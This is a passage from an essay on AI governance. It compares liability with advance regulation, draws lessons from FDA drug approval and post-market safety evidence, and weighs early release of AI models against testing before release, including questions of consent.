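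A developer usually knows its model better than any official does, which is mostly a reason to rely on liability for AI. But governments have secret information about weapons and attackers, so they may know more about some of the gravest risks. No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, which is another reason to use rules for those risks. Rules also have an advantage for hidden harms, because a woman who never learns that she received worse salary advice can't sue over it. Liability costs little to run when harm is rare, since nobody goes to court until harm occurs. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so checking those models in advance needn't be expensive either.

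Shavell concluded that society was broadly sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. On his reasoning, broken spreadsheets count as ordinary accidents, and help with biological weapons counts as a serious hazard. A chatbot giving the wrong dose of paracetamol is harder to place, because the developer could afford to compensate a family, but the family may never find out that the chatbot was wrong.

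Rules and liability can also work together. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell showed why neither is enough alone. A regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability varies with the harm each company does, but companies can escape lawsuits or be unable to pay damages. Under both, the standard guards against carelessness, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the most dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires.

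Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Under negligence law, a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, and it can't know in advance how much care the court will demand. In their earlier working paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) showed that this uncertainty has two opposing effects. A company that may escape payment gains less from preventing accidents, but extra care also improves its chances in court. Companies take too little care when the uncertainty is large, because the first effect is then stronger, and too much when it is small.

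The next table illustrates their argument with invented numbers. A developer can test for 10 or 20 days at $1 million a day. It initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a court would accept no testing. A law requiring at least 10 days rules that out, so the developer raises its estimates of the chances of the stricter outcomes in proportion.

| In millions of dollars, except chances | 10 days | 20 days |
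|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | 10 | 20 |
| Expected harm to the public | 30 | 15 |
| Total cost to society | 40 | 35 |
| Chance of losing in court, without the law | 45% | 30% |
| Developer's expected cost, without the law | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| Chance of losing in court, with the law | 64% | 43% |
| Developer's expected cost, with the law | 29.3 | 26.4 |

Without a legal minimum, the developer tests for 10 days, although 20 would be better for society. A law requiring only the 10 days it already planned leads it to test for 20. This is why Kolstad and colleagues would set the legal minimum below the ideal amount of care. If a regulator required 20 days, the fear of lawsuits might push developers to test wastefully beyond that.

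The result depends on how companies revise their guesses about the courts, and Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that the argument needs a mild extra premise. It also holds only where companies take too little care to begin with, which seems likely for AI. Kolstad and colleagues cited genetic engineering, then new, as a technology for which nobody could predict the legal standard, and courts have had little chance to rule on how much testing a chatbot needs. Character.AI's settlement, for instance, left that question open.

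Kolstad and colleagues also described cases in which liability has no effect and regulators have to rely on rules alone. In one, the harm is so new that its consequences are unclear, but people suspect they would be catastrophic. In another, the harm is spread so thinly that the victims don't notice it. AI may cause both kinds of harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives death and serious injury as another reason to use both liability and rules, because money can only partly compensate for them.

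### What medicines show

Medicines are a useful test of these ideas because regulators have long combined trials before sale with monitoring afterwards. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally expects at least two adequate and well-controlled trials before it approves a new medicine. The agency has also come to rely more on evidence from after approval.

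Drug trials can't catch every risk. A trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including a case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. If a million people then take the medicine, about 100 will have that side effect. The Hospitalist notes that some risks also take years to appear.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often new risks came to light in all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. These were 183 conventional drugs and 39 biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms). The researchers tracked each medicine until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and safety announcements.

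They found 123 events affecting 71 (32%) of the medicines: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 announcements. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years.

Only three of the 222 medicines left the market over safety, and most of the others in the affected third needed stronger warnings, so the trials didn't necessarily fail for that third. The study couldn't include medicines that companies abandoned after bad trials or that the FDA refused to approve, so it can't show how much harm the trials prevented. Lists of faults in released AI models likewise can't show how much harm testing before release prevented.

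The evidence on rushed reviews is mixed. Safety events were about 2.2 times as frequent among medicines with accelerated approval, which companies can often get with fewer and shorter trials, and 1.9 times as frequent among those approved close to the FDA's deadline. But medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, perhaps because their evidence was clearer. The researchers compared existing records rather than assigning medicines to fast or slow review, so they can't say whether rushing caused the safety events.

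A later study of cancer drugs, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found safety actions for 36 of the 52 drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 (69%). The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. The 69% isn't comparable with the earlier 32%, because this study also counted ordinary new warnings, which made up most of the actions. Only six of the 52 drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons.

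Downing told Pharmacy Times, in *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, that these findings show the need for useful evidence both before and after approval. Under the formula, medicines need both because q in trials is high for common side effects but low for rare ones, and deaths make K in the loss large.

Requiring both testing before release and monitoring after it doesn't guarantee that both happen. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the company's policy director Amanda Craig Deckard said that drug companies don't always carry out the monitoring they owe after approval. She blamed the emphasis on getting into the market and regulators' limited resources. Software companies, by contrast, came to rely on outsiders to report flaws, perhaps because they did less testing before sale. She thinks AI needs both approaches but doubts that anyone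 can give them equal emphasis. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in how strict the rules become, but her point about incentives is sound, because a developer that has already launched its model has less reason to finish an inconvenient study of it.

### Where the comparison fails

The FDA approves a medicine for particular conditions at particular doses, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, proposes starting with the tasks that matter most to patients and doctors, and testing each for accuracy, safety and usefulness. An answer can be accurate and still dangerous, for instance if it gives precise details to someone who wants to harm themselves.

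Evidence about a medicine also builds up over decades because the molecule stays the same, whereas evidence about a model goes out of date when the developer replaces that model.

Medicines mostly harm the people who take them, whereas attackers who misuse an AI model may harm people who have never used it. Attackers also adapt to get around safety rules. No trial can estimate how many criminals will think of a particular way to misuse a model, as a drug trial can estimate how many patients will get a rash.

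The provider of a hosted AI model can sometimes correct a fault for most of its users within days, which shortens t₂ and makes early release easier to justify than it is for a drug. The FDA can only warn people about a medicine or withdraw it, because nobody can repair a drug's molecule, so none of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted was a repair. Models with open weights lose most of this advantage over drugs.

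### The case for releasing early

Delaying a model's release can harm people, especially when the alternative is worse, but the people harmed are hard to identify. For example, people don't complain publicly about the better medical answer an unreleased model would have given them. GPT-6 Astra repeated earlier models' factual errors less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so each day OpenAI held it back left people with a model that made more of those errors.

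This is a strong argument, but it's easy to overstate b. Each day of delay, people lose only the difference between the new model and the best one they already have, which may be small. Many tests also cause no delay, because testers can run them while the developer is still training the model or trying it out on staff. For those tests, d is zero and only c is left.

The Tamil paracetamol fault shows how much that matters. In the earlier example, it put ten children a week in hospital. If each stay costs $10,000 and the fault lasts eight weeks, the loss is $800,000, not counting lasting injury. If a new model has a 5% chance of containing the fault, and a pharmacist who checks has a 90% chance of catching it, the check saves an expected $36,000. A pharmacist can do it in an afternoon, so a developer's hurry doesn't justify skipping it.

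Supporters of early release also argue that real use teaches more than any test, and for many faults they're right. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that real health questions often differ dramatically from those in test sets, and that people change how they ask as they get used to a model. But the same researchers doubt that complaints will be enough, and want developers and hospitals to actively look for problems after release. A limited release can provide many of the same lessons while putting fewer people at risk.

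Finally, OpenAI argues that gradual releases give society time to adapt. Teachers can't redesign homework around a chatbot they've never seen, and a hospital can't train nurses to question advice from a tool it doesn't have. If developers kept their models secret for two years, people would have to adapt to two years of change at once.

Adaptation works best when changes are visible and slow, and works badly against an attack that succeeds the first time. If a model's abilities make such attacks possible, delaying its release can give society time to adapt. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the maintainers of important software first, which gave these defenders a chance to adapt before the public did.

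### The case for testing first

Releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one. A developer that releases a dangerous model may cause deaths, or publish weights that nobody can recall. Delaying a safe model loses some days of benefit, but waiting has a value of its own because the developer can still release the model later.

However large L is, a delay is worthwhile only if something happens during it that could change the decision. Critics say the argument for delay would justify waiting forever, since someone can imagine a catastrophe for any model, but this condition rules that out. If no test can detect the danger, q is close to zero and another ten days of testing is pointless. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model at all, or only to people it trusts.

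A harder objection is that if a rival will release an equally dangerous model next week, holding this one back prevents only a week of harm. L should then include only the harm that this release adds, which might be very little. But if every developer reasons this way, they will all release untested models, and each can truthfully say that its own made little difference. This is a good argument for a rule that binds all developers, rather than leaving the decision to each company.

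The Centre for Future Generations gives a 2018 crash as an example of how competition can weaken safety. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. By the centre's account, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overcautious compared with competitors' cars.

That pedestrian had not agreed to take part in a test. Medical researchers generally have to tell people what a study involves and get their consent, and the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics, adds that the people who bear a study's risks should be the same people who benefit. Technology companies often experiment on customers with far fewer safeguards. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw to find out whether it affected their mood, and many were angry when they learned of it two years later. A company that releases an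 untested model to see what goes wrong is doing something similar, usually with the terms of service as the only consent.

A release can be acceptable without the consent of everyone it affects. People share the road with cars they didn't approve, and society couldn't function if everyone could veto new products. People who would benefit from a model didn't agree to wait for it either. But this doesn't excuse a developer that knows of a risk and doesn't disclose it, or that chose not to run an easy test that could have revealed one.

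How much consent a developer can get depends on who is at risk. A programmer who has read that an experimental coding tool sometimes deletes files can accept that risk and keep backups. A parent who asks an ordinary chatbot in Tamil about a dose of medicine doesn't know that its Tamil answers are untested. The developer could warn her, but a warning is a poor substitute for having a pharmacist check the answers. The child who takes the medicine can't consent, and neither can patients in a hospital that somebody attacks with the model's help. Because the developer can't ask these people, it has to test for harms to them before release or let someone else do so.
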